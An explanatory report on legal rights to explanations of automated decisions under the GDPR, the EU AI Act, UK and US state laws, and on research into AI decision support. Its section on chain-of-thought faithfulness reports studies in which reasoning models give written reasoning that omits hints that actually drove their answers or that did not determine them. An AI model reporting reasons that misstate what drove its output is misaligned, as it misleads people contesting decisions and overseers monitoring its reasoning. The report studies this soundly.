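The court held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The organisation must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in using someone's data to reach the result. The court arrived at this wording partly by comparing translations of Article 15. Where the English text has "logic", the Czech has a word for procedure and the Polish has one for principles.

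It based the right to an explanation on the right to contest. People who can't understand the reasons for an automated decision before they challenge it do not get the full protection Article 22 is meant to provide. The explanation must therefore be concise and easy to understand, and an organisation can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

This is also why sending CK the formula would not be enough. In the court's view, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. According to the Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how.

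The court did not rule on every item in the expert's list. It clearly requires disclosure of the first item, her own data, and the official guidelines it quotes do not require disclosure of the full algorithm. It left the Vienna court to decide about the values and intervals. A short formula like the invented one might well be intelligible, so the ruling does not stop a company from publishing one.

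If the Vienna court finds that the assessment Dun & Bradstreet actually sent differed from the contradictory score, the company must give CK that assessment and explain faithfully how it came about.

The court was more open to counterfactuals. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation as sufficiently clear if it told CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. In the invented example, Dun & Bradstreet could tell her that she would have passed with one move instead of two. That helps her if the second move was recorded in error, but it also lets the company avoid explaining why her district counted. Since the court offered counterfactuals as one possibility, national courts can ask for more.

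Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a business secret. The court also held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal its secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the affected person may see. CK might therefore never see the list of other people's scores, but a judge, helped by an expert, could use it to check the company's account.

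That is an improvement on Eric Loomis's case, where even the judges could not find out how COMPAS worked. But the process is slow. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, more than five years after CK had won a final judgment in Austria, and then sent the case back to Vienna for a decision. Few people would go to so much trouble over a phone contract, and a patient waiting for treatment could not wait that long.

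### The AI Act's duties and the uses it lists

The GDPR leaves out decisions in which a human plays a meaningful part, and most decision support involves such decisions. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many of them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's text with the July 2026 changes. The Act places most of its duties on the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

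Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, resist automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output.

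Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A nurse like Melissa Beebe, who thought she needed a physician's approval to override a sepsis alert, would benefit only if her hospital made her an overseer. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic records for at least six months, so a person who complains later may find that the records have been deleted.

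Affected persons first appear near the end of Article 26. If a deployer uses a system listed in Annex III of the Act to make or help make decisions about people, it must tell them so. The list includes these uses:

- **Health:** deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, ranking emergency calls, and sorting emergency patients by urgency.
- **Insurance and credit:** assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance, and judging whether people are creditworthy.
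- **Benefits:** deciding eligibility for essential public benefits, and granting, reducing, stopping or reclaiming them.
- **Policing:** assessing someone's risk of offending or becoming a victim, judging the reliability of evidence, profiling people during an investigation, and lie detection.
- **Justice:** helping judges to research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and similar uses in arbitration and other private dispute resolution.

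The Dutch childcare benefits system would be on this list, since the authorities used it to decide whose allowance to examine and reclaimed the money. A European version of the American AI Arbitrator probably would be too. But the insurance item covers only risk assessment and pricing. A private insurer that uses software to decide whether to pay for a patient's treatment does neither in the ordinary sense, so the denials described in the previous section could fall outside the list. A listed system that does not profile people can also avoid high-risk status if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

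Under Article 86 of the AI Act, someone who thinks a decision based on a listed system's output has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights has the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, but it need not be fully automated. Where another EU law already provides this right, as the GDPR does for automated decisions, that law applies instead.

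If a European benefits office cut a woman's home care the way Arkansas cut Tammy Dobbs's, it might tell her under Article 86 that software had used a questionnaire to put her in a certain group, that an official had adopted the number of care hours set for that group, and that her answers about mobility had counted most. She would know more than Dobbs's nurse did, but she might still not learn that the software had mishandled her illness, and Article 86 doesn't oblige the office to consider her reply. Article 85 lets her complain to the authority that enforces the Act. The authority will take her complaint into account in its supervision but will not decide how many hours of care she gets.

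### Whether Article 86 already applies

The AI Act was due to apply in general from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, Parliament and the Council adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postpones the first three sections of Chapter III. These sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

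Going by the Act's wording, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because it is in Chapter IX, which the amended Article 113 does not postpone. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date, though its note may predate the amendment. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) confirms that obligations the amendment does not address keep their original dates.

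In practice, hardly anyone can rely on Article 86 of the EU AI Act yet, because it covers high-risk systems and the article that determines which systems are high-risk has been postponed to December 2027. An affected person could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, so it can apply without the classification rules.

Even if a court agreed with her, Article 111 would be a second obstacle. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the new date of December 2027, the Act applies to its "operators", a term that includes deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. The deployer of any listed system in use in 2026 could therefore argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 until someone significantly redesigns the system. A court would have to settle the point, but the deployer's reading follows the text closely.

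The exemption could last a long time. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a provider that lawfully placed even one unit of a model on the market before the deadline can keep selling that model as long as its design stays the same. An insurer could install such a system in 2029 without any of these duties. Systems intended for public authorities, such as those used in benefits, policing and courts, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Frequent software updates will also end the exemption for many private systems, though providers have a reason to argue that each update is minor.

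### An argument graph, a test report and a hearing

These rules favour no technology, but they suit the three main approaches to contestability differently.

A deployer that builds its recommendations from explicit arguments has an advantage under Article 15(1)(h), because the arguments are the principles actually applied. Printing the whole graph would not be enough, since most people would find thirty arguments with base scores and a formula as hard to follow as Dun & Bradstreet's algorithm. But the deployer could tell the 85-year-old in the ArgEval test that the system scored surgery low because surgeons cannot safely remove a tumour from the thalamus, and that the system took the tumour's location from his scan report. That explanation is short, shows how the system used his data, and gives him something to dispute.

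The advantage disappears if the graph did not produce the recommendation. If an opaque model chose the treatment and a language model wrote supporting arguments afterwards, those arguments would clearly explain a procedure that the system did not use to choose the treatment.

A test report does not provide the explanation that Article 15(1)(h) requires. The results of the MASAI trial would not explain why the software gave a particular woman's mammogram a low score. Nor would they show what role the software played in her case, which Article 86 requires to be explained for listed uses. But test results are much of the information that Article 13 requires for deployers, rather than patients, because a hospital choosing and supervising a system needs to know how often it is wrong.

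Simple models come closest to satisfying every provision. A points score like the one for stroke risk is already a concise statement of the procedure.

Article 22 requires something like a hearing, because a person can hardly contest a decision unless someone considers her objection. It need not be formal or involve witnesses, and the reviewer may work for the organisation that made the decision. Since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the organisation must also explain how it reached its decision before the hearing. A bank that offered a prompt, sympathetic review but could not explain its decision would break the law.

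### Changes to Article 22 in the EU and the UK

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. The new version would list the conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions, replacing people's right not to be subject to them. It would also allow automation to count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision, which would let more lenders and insurers use the contract exception. People would keep the right to contest these decisions.

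The Commission made this proposal separately from the AI Act amendments, and it was still a proposal when the amendments took effect in July 2026. They expressly leave the GDPR unaffected. Article 22 therefore keeps the wording that the Court of Justice interpreted unless Parliament and the Council adopt the change.

The UK, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already gone further by replacing its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, in force since February 2026, organisations may automate significant decisions on any ordinary legal basis for using the data. The old restrictions survive mainly for decisions that rely on sensitive information, such as health records. A decision counts as automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, and a purely formal signature does not count as meaningful.

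In return for being allowed to automate a decision, an organisation in Britain must give the affected person information about the decision, let her make representations, provide human intervention on request, and allow her to contest the result. These safeguards apply whatever the reason for the automation, so a British benefit claimant has them by statute, while a claimant elsewhere in Europe depends on her national law. The phrase "information about the decision" is a weakness because it could mean much less than an explanation of the procedure and principles. British courts may take the Court of Justice's recent judgments into account but do not have to follow them.

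### The Council of Europe and the American states

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires governments to ensure that people have enough information to contest decisions that an AI system made or "substantially informed". This covers decision support as well as automation, so on paper the treaty goes further than either EU law, because it combines the AI Act's wider scope with the GDPR's right to contest.

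The treaty is also weaker, since it binds states and gives nobody a right to demand anything from an insurer. Governments may choose how to deal with private companies, and affected persons need only receive the information "where appropriate and applicable". The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members.

The United States has no general federal equivalent, so much depends on the state. Minnesota's privacy law, in force since July 2025, gives people a right to question the result when a company profiles them for an important decision. They can learn the reason for the result and, if feasible, what they could have done to get a different one. They can also review the data. If the data were wrong, the company must correct them and reconsider the decision. But the law does not apply to government bodies, insurers or health records that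 federal privacy rules already cover, so most of the decisions discussed here fall outside it.

Companies must comply with California's rules on automated decisions from January 2027. Someone who has faced a significant decision on a job, a loan or healthcare can ask how the software used their information to produce its output. Companies must usually let people opt out of automation, unless the company lets them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment.

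Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered decisions in healthcare, insurance, lending, employment, housing and essential government services whenever AI was a substantial factor, even if a person had the final say. Anyone who received an adverse decision was to get the principal reasons, an account of how far the AI had contributed, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the Act from February to June 2026, then moved to replace it with a narrower law starting in January 2027. Anyone challenging a decision in Colorado therefore first has to check which version applied when the decision was made.

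### Reasons to challenge and mere information

| Law | What triggers the right | Who must answer | What they must explain | Right to contest | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Solely automated decision with significant effects, including a score that others draw strongly on | The organisation that made the decision or score | Procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Yes, for contract and consent; otherwise national law decides | May 2018 |
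| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system | The deployer | Role of the AI and main elements of the decision | No | August 2026 on its wording; little effect before December 2027 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The organisation responsible | Information about the decision | Yes | February 2026 |
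| Council of Europe treaty | Decision that AI made or substantially informed | The state, through its own laws | Enough to contest the decision | Yes, once national law provides it | After five ratifications |
| Minnesota privacy law | Profiling for an important decision | The company | Reason for the result and, if feasible, how to change it | Yes; reconsideration if data were wrong | July 2025 |
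| California rules | Software that largely replaces human judgment in a significant decision | The company | How it used the person's information | Only if the company offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | January 2027 |
| Colorado AI Act (2024 version) | Adverse decision in which AI was a substantial factor | The deployer | Principal reasons and the AI's contribution | Yes, with human review where feasible | Postponed to June 2026; narrower replacement planned for January 2027 |

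The GDPR, as the Court of Justice now reads it, requires reasons that people can challenge, explained well enough to support that challenge. The 2024 version of Colorado's Act does the same for a wider range of decisions, and the Council of Europe treaty requires governments to do the same. Minnesota's law also entitles people to reasons, but companies must reconsider a decision only if the data were wrong. The loan applicant with the career breaks could learn why she was refused and object that the rule was unfair, but the company would not have to reconsider because its record of her breaks was accurate.

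The AI Act gives affected people information but no matching right to reply, and it gives deployers much more information. California's rules are similar unless a company chooses to offer an appeal. British law, by contrast, gives people a clear right to contest a decision but specifies little about the reasons they will receive.

No law in the table requires an organisation to change the reasoning it applies to everyone after one person wins a challenge. If CK shows that Dun & Bradstreet treated her unfairly, the phone company can give her the contract, and Dun & Bradstreet can keep scoring everyone else with the same formula until a regulator or another court intervenes.

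## Whether the stated arguments determine the recommendation

CK's very good credit score could not explain why she was refused, but unfaithful explanations are rarely that easy to spot. Suppose a language model recommends a scan and gives the patient's age as the reason, and her doctor shows that the record has the wrong age. If age never affected the recommendation, correcting it will not change the recommendation, and the model can give another reason that is just as irrelevant.

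### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested whether this text mentions what influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with a hint that pointed to one answer, such as an expert's opinion or an answer key in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful account would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent, as Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026). The accounts that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation was no more reliable.

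In a hospital, the hint might be a referral letter in which a senior doctor names a diagnosis. The model could adopt that diagnosis but cite only the patient's symptoms as its reasons. A nurse who responded to the points about the symptoms would not be addressing the letter, which was the real influence.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found that they mentioned the hints between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which was also tested in 2025, scored higher this time, at 74.8 per cent, so the rates can't be read as progress since then. Young's hints were more explicit, he defined a mention more broadly, and the developer may have updated the model. Two ways of judging the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates of 69.7 and 82.6 per cent. Rates also varied with the type of hint, from 79.4 per cent for stolen answer keys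 to only 35.5 per cent for a false claim that the model had chosen the same answer before.

If a clinic shows patients only the final answer, they may see even less than these figures suggest. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning traces but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

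Clinical software also takes much of its information from retrieved records rather than from what a doctor types. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the source of information affects disclosure. They gave 15 open-weight models clues about a user's preferences, such as her politics, and put the same text either in her message or in the output of a software tool. When the answer followed the clue, all 15 models were less likely to write that they were tailoring it if the clue came through the tool. Instructing the models to name their sources narrowed this gap in only seven, and in four of those mainly because they disclosed clues in the user's message less often. None of the clues were clinical, but a colleague's mistaken note in a records system would also reach the model through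 a tool.

### Medical reasons that make no difference

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six language models 150 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted the concepts from the question one at a time and asked it again. Only 23.3 per cent of the deletions changed the answer. The rate was 21.2 per cent for correct answers and 39.8 per cent for wrong ones.

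These numbers are hard to interpret. A sound diagnosis often has several independent grounds, so removing one should not change it, which may be why the correct answers changed less. But rewording a question without changing its content also changed the answer about 22 per cent of the time, averaged over the six models, so some of the changes after a deletion may have been ordinary instability.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, altered clinical details instead of deleting them. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", a model still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same drug. Across 11 models with readable reasoning, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change in 72.9 per cent of edits. Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians who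 reviewed 197 edited questions thought the original answer was still defensible in 98.5 per cent of them. A doctor might also pass over a detail that makes no difference. It is more telling that accuracy stayed about the same when the researchers corrupted the written reasoning, or asked for an answer without any. Most of the models were small, so stronger ones may behave differently.

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a smaller study by Afolabi and colleagues with similar results. Only about a tenth of the reasoning steps individually affected the answer, and deleting steps improved predictions about as often as it worsened them.

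Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that tests with hints exaggerate the problem. A short text can't mention everything that influenced an answer, so leaving out a hint may make the account incomplete rather than false. When they replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots, more than 20 per cent of the answers changed in many settings, so the reasoning had affected those answers even though it omitted the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model given 16 attempts mentioned it at least once in nearly 90 per cent of cases, but extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was in the metadata.

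Written reasoning can fairly be defended as a partial account, but it can still mislead someone who wants to contest a decision, because the missing part may be what decided it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, therefore require a faithful explanation to include every critical cause and to consist of steps that affected the conclusion. They think chains of thought are useful for communication and monitoring, but need further checks when offered as explanations. They had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and it classified 14 of the 35 medical papers as relying on the technique to explain how a model worked.

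### What an argument graph guarantees

An argument graph avoids part of this problem because a fixed formula computes the recommendation from the graph alone. Dejl and colleagues call such explanations "faithful by construction".

The guarantee covers only the calculation, and by then a language model has done most of the work:

| Step in ArgEval | Done by | What the graph does not explain |
|---|---|---|
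| Writing the arguments and their conditions | language model | why it included these arguments and left out others |
| Setting the base scores | language model | why an argument deserves 0.88 and not 0.7 |
| Extracting the patient's facts | language model | whether it read the notes correctly |
| Removing arguments that don't apply | ordinary program | nothing |
| Calculating the final score | ordinary program | nothing |

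The mistake about the tumour in the thalamus, for example, arose when the model extracted the facts. The formula then produced the wrong score because its input was wrong, although the calculation itself was correct.

A model could also choose an answer first and then write arguments and scores to fit it. A finding by Mirtaheri and Belkin, reported in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), makes this a realistic worry. They used a model's internal activity, measured before it had written any reasoning, to predict whether it would use a hint. Their predictions were as accurate as those of another language model that read the full reasoning afterwards.

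The argumentative LLMs that Freedman and colleagues built see the claim while they write the arguments for and against it, so they could tailor those arguments to a conclusion they already favour, even if the calculation that follows is correct. ArgEval is less prone to this because its model writes and scores the arguments before it sees any patient, so it can't adjust them to suit a particular case. It could still misread a patient's notes in a way that happens to favour one treatment.

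### Where the scores come from

*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of setting the arguments' base scores. The simplest is to ask the language model for a number. The other three have the model generate ten texts and measure how similar the texts are in meaning, assuming that a model with good grounds for a claim will produce much the same text each time.

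The researchers tested these methods with three models, three sets of 500 claims and four kinds of graph, for a total of 36 configurations. Asking the model for the scores directly gave the most accurate verdicts in 25 configurations and was not significantly worse than the best method in the other 11. The difference was sometimes large. On one set of claims, 65.6 per cent of verdicts were right when the model Gemma 2 supplied the scores directly, against 46.4 to 52.6 per cent with the other methods.

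The models were small, and the researchers ran each configuration only once. The three more complicated methods may also have performed worse because their results had to be converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The study judged the scores by the final verdicts, so a doctor can't use it to check whether a particular argument deserves its score of 0.85.

The claim at the top of the graph needs a base score too, and Zhou and colleagues either fixed it at 0.5 or had the model estimate it. With GPT-4o-mini and direct scoring, using the estimate raised accuracy in every test, by 4.6 to 9.6 percentage points. Part of the accuracy therefore came from a base score that no argument in the graph explains. If that score is 0.9, an objector could defeat every supporting argument, still have an attack of strength 0.4, and lose. The claim would score 0.9 − (0.9 × 0.4) = 0.54. Starting every option at 0.5 removes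 this hidden advantage. Doing so lowered accuracy here but improved the results in ArgEval.

### Two formulas with opposite answers

Even when everyone accepts the arguments and their scores, the recommendation can depend on the formula that combines them. For example, a treatment might have a base score of 0.5, three supporting arguments, each of strength 0.6, and one attacking argument of strength 0.95. The software recommends any treatment that scores above 0.5.

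DF-QuAD combines the supporters into 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. That is slightly less than 0.95, so the treatment scores 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.014), or about 0.49, and fails.

The quadratic energy formula, which Nico Potyka published in 2018, adds up the supporters and subtracts the attackers. This gives an "energy" *E* of 1.8 − 0.95 = 0.85. The final strength of an argument with base score *b* is then:

- b + (1 − b) × E² / (1 + E²), if *E* is positive
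- b − b × E² / (1 + E²), if *E* is negative

Here E² / (1 + E²) is 0.42, so the treatment scores 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.42), or about 0.71, and passes comfortably.

| Arguments about the treatment | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| Three supporters of 0.6, one attacker of 0.95 | 0.493 | 0.710 |
| The same, after someone defeats one supporter | 0.445 | 0.529 |
| The same, after someone defeats two supporters | 0.325 | 0.445 |
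| One supporter of 0.95, three attackers of 0.6 | 0.507 | 0.290 |

Under DF-QuAD, combined support can never exceed 1, so it is hard for several moderate arguments to outweigh one very strong one. Under quadratic energy, their strengths add up without a cap. The bottom row shows that neither formula is always more lenient. The formulas also differ in how much an objector must do. Under DF-QuAD, a doctor who opposes this treatment already has the outcome she wants, but under quadratic energy she must defeat two of the three supporting arguments to get it.

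The better formula depends on what the arguments are. If the supporters are three independent trials, adding their strengths is sensible. If they are three reports of the same trial, or if the attacker is a deadly drug interaction, quadratic energy gives the supporters too much influence.

Defenders of argument graphs can reply that at least everyone can see this choice. A hospital can fix the formula and threshold in advance and apply them to every patient, much as a court fixes the burden of proof before it hears the evidence. An objector can then repeat the calculation with another formula and show that the choice changed the recommendation in her case. Nobody can do this with a chain of thought, because how the model weighs its reasons isn't written down anywhere. The reply is good, provided the hospital commits before it knows which formula gives the results it wants. The hospital could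 also run both formulas and send the cases where they disagree to a specialist.

### Invented cases and links to sources

Some arguments rest on authorities that don't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and when the court asked for copies, they supplied invented texts. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine and ordered them to write to the real judges named as authors of the fake decisions.

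The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of cases in which courts have dealt with material invented by AI. It contained more than 500 by November 2025. The number of filings with false citations must be higher, because the database includes only those that somebody noticed. Courts have fined lawyers, ordered them to pay costs and referred them to their regulators. In June 2025 the High Court in London warned that lawyers who cite invented cases risk proceedings for contempt. In one of the claims before it, 18 of 45 cited cases did not exist. In October 2025 two American federal judges also acknowledged that members of their staff had used AI to draft orders that the judges later had to withdraw because of errors.

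Vasileiou and colleagues propose linking arguments to source passages, but have not tested this. Such links would have stopped the brief in *Mata*, because it cited cases that did not exist and so had no passages to link to. An ordinary program can check that the words an argument relies on appear in the source, as long as the source comes from a trusted collection and not from the language model.

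The ArgEval record that Dejl and colleagues describe links guideline passages to each treatment but not to individual arguments, so a doctor who doubts one argument against surgery may have to read everything the guidelines say about surgery.

A model can also misreport a passage that does exist. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested models on documents whose content they were supposed to follow. On the paper's "opposing sources", 65.1 per cent of Claude's reasoning included an argument that the source was misinformation before the output departed from it. GPT-4o's main failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it. Even if a guideline is wrong, a doctor needs to know what it says. A link lets her find a misreport quickly, but only if she opens it and reads the passage. She also has to check that the guideline is current, as a lawyer has to check that no later court has overruled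 a case.

### Testing the whole system with altered cases

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) judges an explanation by whether it helps predict what a model will do when someone edits the input. In one example, a model misstated the range of numbers that a short program could produce in 26 of 30 attempts. The proposed explanation was that the labels "max" and "min" in the program had misled it. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts. *Position* (2026) describes a similar check for written reasoning, in which a tester changes the factors that the reasoning called decisive.

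The same method would work on an argument graph. For the 85-year-old man in the ArgEval test, the graph implies that surgery would score 0.63 instead of 0.02 if surgeons could safely remove his tumour. Both supporting arguments would then apply, and only the argument about elderly patients would oppose them. A tester would rewrite his scan report to describe an operable tumour and run the system again from the notes, because changing the extracted fact directly would test only the arithmetic.

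A full test would need several kinds of change, with the formula, threshold and expected results fixed beforehand:

1. Change facts that the arguments depend on, both singly and in groups, since a recommendation with several good grounds should survive the loss of one.
2. Change things that no argument mentions, such as the patient's name, or add a remark that the consultant favours surgery. The scores should stay the same.
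3. Reverse what an argument claims and have the model score it again. If it still gets 0.85, the score doesn't depend on the content.
4. Rerun the original notes, and reworded versions of them, to find out how much the results vary anyway.

The stated arguments determine the recommendation if they predict the effects of these changes well on cases the developers have not used, and if details the arguments don't mention make no difference beyond normal variation. Testers could apply the same changes, except the third, to an ordinary language model's written reasoning and compare the results.

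Most of this requires only submitting cases and reading the results, so a hospital could do it without examining the model's internal activity. Examining that activity may add little for now, since Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools for reading it and none improved predictions over reading the transcript. A failure would also help locate the fault. If the consultant's remark changed ArgEval's score for surgery, the hospital should first check the extracted facts, because no other step uses the patient's notes.

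## Whether arguments help professionals catch wrong recommendations

An argument graph could pass all of these tests and still recommend the wrong treatment, for instance because it relies on an outdated guideline, and someone would then have to notice the error. Advocates of argument-based systems expect doctors who see the reasons for and against a treatment to reject bad advice more often than doctors who see only the recommendation. Researchers can test this by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice.

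### What overall accuracy hides

Suppose software advises two doctors on the same 100 cases and is right about 90 of them. The first doctor accepts all of the advice. The second rejects most of the wrong advice and gets those cases right, but she also rejects some good advice and gets those cases wrong.

| | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted (over-reliance) | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
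| Right advice rejected (under-reliance) | 0 of 90 | 8 of 90 |
| Correct decisions | 90 | 90 |

The two doctors are equally accurate, but only the second protects against the software's mistakes. A hospital might prefer her if wrong advice is likely to kill someone, and the first doctor if patients suffer more when staff ignore good advice. It can't make that choice from a study that reports only accuracy.

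### Highlighted X-rays

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran the best-known early experiment with deliberately bad advice. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or COPD. They assessed two patients alone, six with a model's predictions and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. Some predictions came from a model that the researchers had biased. About half the clinicians also saw explanations, which marked the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

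Without help, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time, according to The Hospitalist. Healthcare Dive reports how the predictions changed this:

| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | up 2.9 points | up 4.4 points |
| Biased | down 11.3 points | down about 9 points |

The explanations recovered only 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, a gain that could easily be chance, even though they plainly showed that something was wrong. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* mentions explanations that highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

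These highlights were heat maps of the kind that Ghassemi and colleagues criticise, not arguments. More clinicians might have objected if the software had stated that the patient probably had pneumonia because her bones were thin. The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on heat maps, but it did not test whether arguments help clinicians catch wrong recommendations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a similar result from a smaller study of 35 neurosurgeons. AI predictions raised their accuracy on brain scans from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent, and adding highlights raised it only to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant improvement.

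Doctors can follow wrong advice even when it comes with no explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

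### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

Doctors can also lose accuracy by underusing good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 doctors access to a language model and found no significant improvement in their diagnoses. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who had only conventional resources. The doctors with access may have ignored some of the model's correct answers or asked it worse questions than the researchers did.

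*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan that tested the opposite danger, that doctors will accept wrong recommendations. The 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 per cent of the participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

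The doctors who received flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The advice contained errors in only half of the first group's cases. If that group did as well as the others when the advice was sound, the gap on the cases with flawed advice was about 28 points.

Accepting wrong advice explains only part of that gap. The comparison group had correct advice on the same cases, so a doctor who spotted an error and ignored it would still have had less help. A third group without ChatGPT would have separated the effect of receiving wrong advice from the effect of lacking correct advice.

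*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a warning instead of an explanation in a similar trial with 72 doctors. Three of the six recommendations again contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers derived these ratings from three other language models. Doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

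A doctor can take in a red light at a glance, unlike an argument graph. But the light doesn't show what is wrong, and it will stay green if all three models miss the same problem. The 7.6-point figure also combines sound and flawed cases, so it doesn't show how many errors the warnings helped doctors catch.

Experimenters plant errors much more often than a good model makes them. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, a 2026 paper, reports a trial of AI support in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations and pathologists harmfully adopted its error in 12. Those 12 are 0.2 per cent of all observations, but 10 per cent of those in which the model was wrong. The overall rate is low more because the model was rarely wrong than because the pathologists caught its errors.

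### Reasoning and citations

Unlike these trials, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared different ways of giving reasons. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and a CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output either as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or as step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the output.

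| What the radiologists saw | How often GPT-4's first choice was right | Gain in accuracy over no AI | How often they followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was wrong as well as its diagnosis.)

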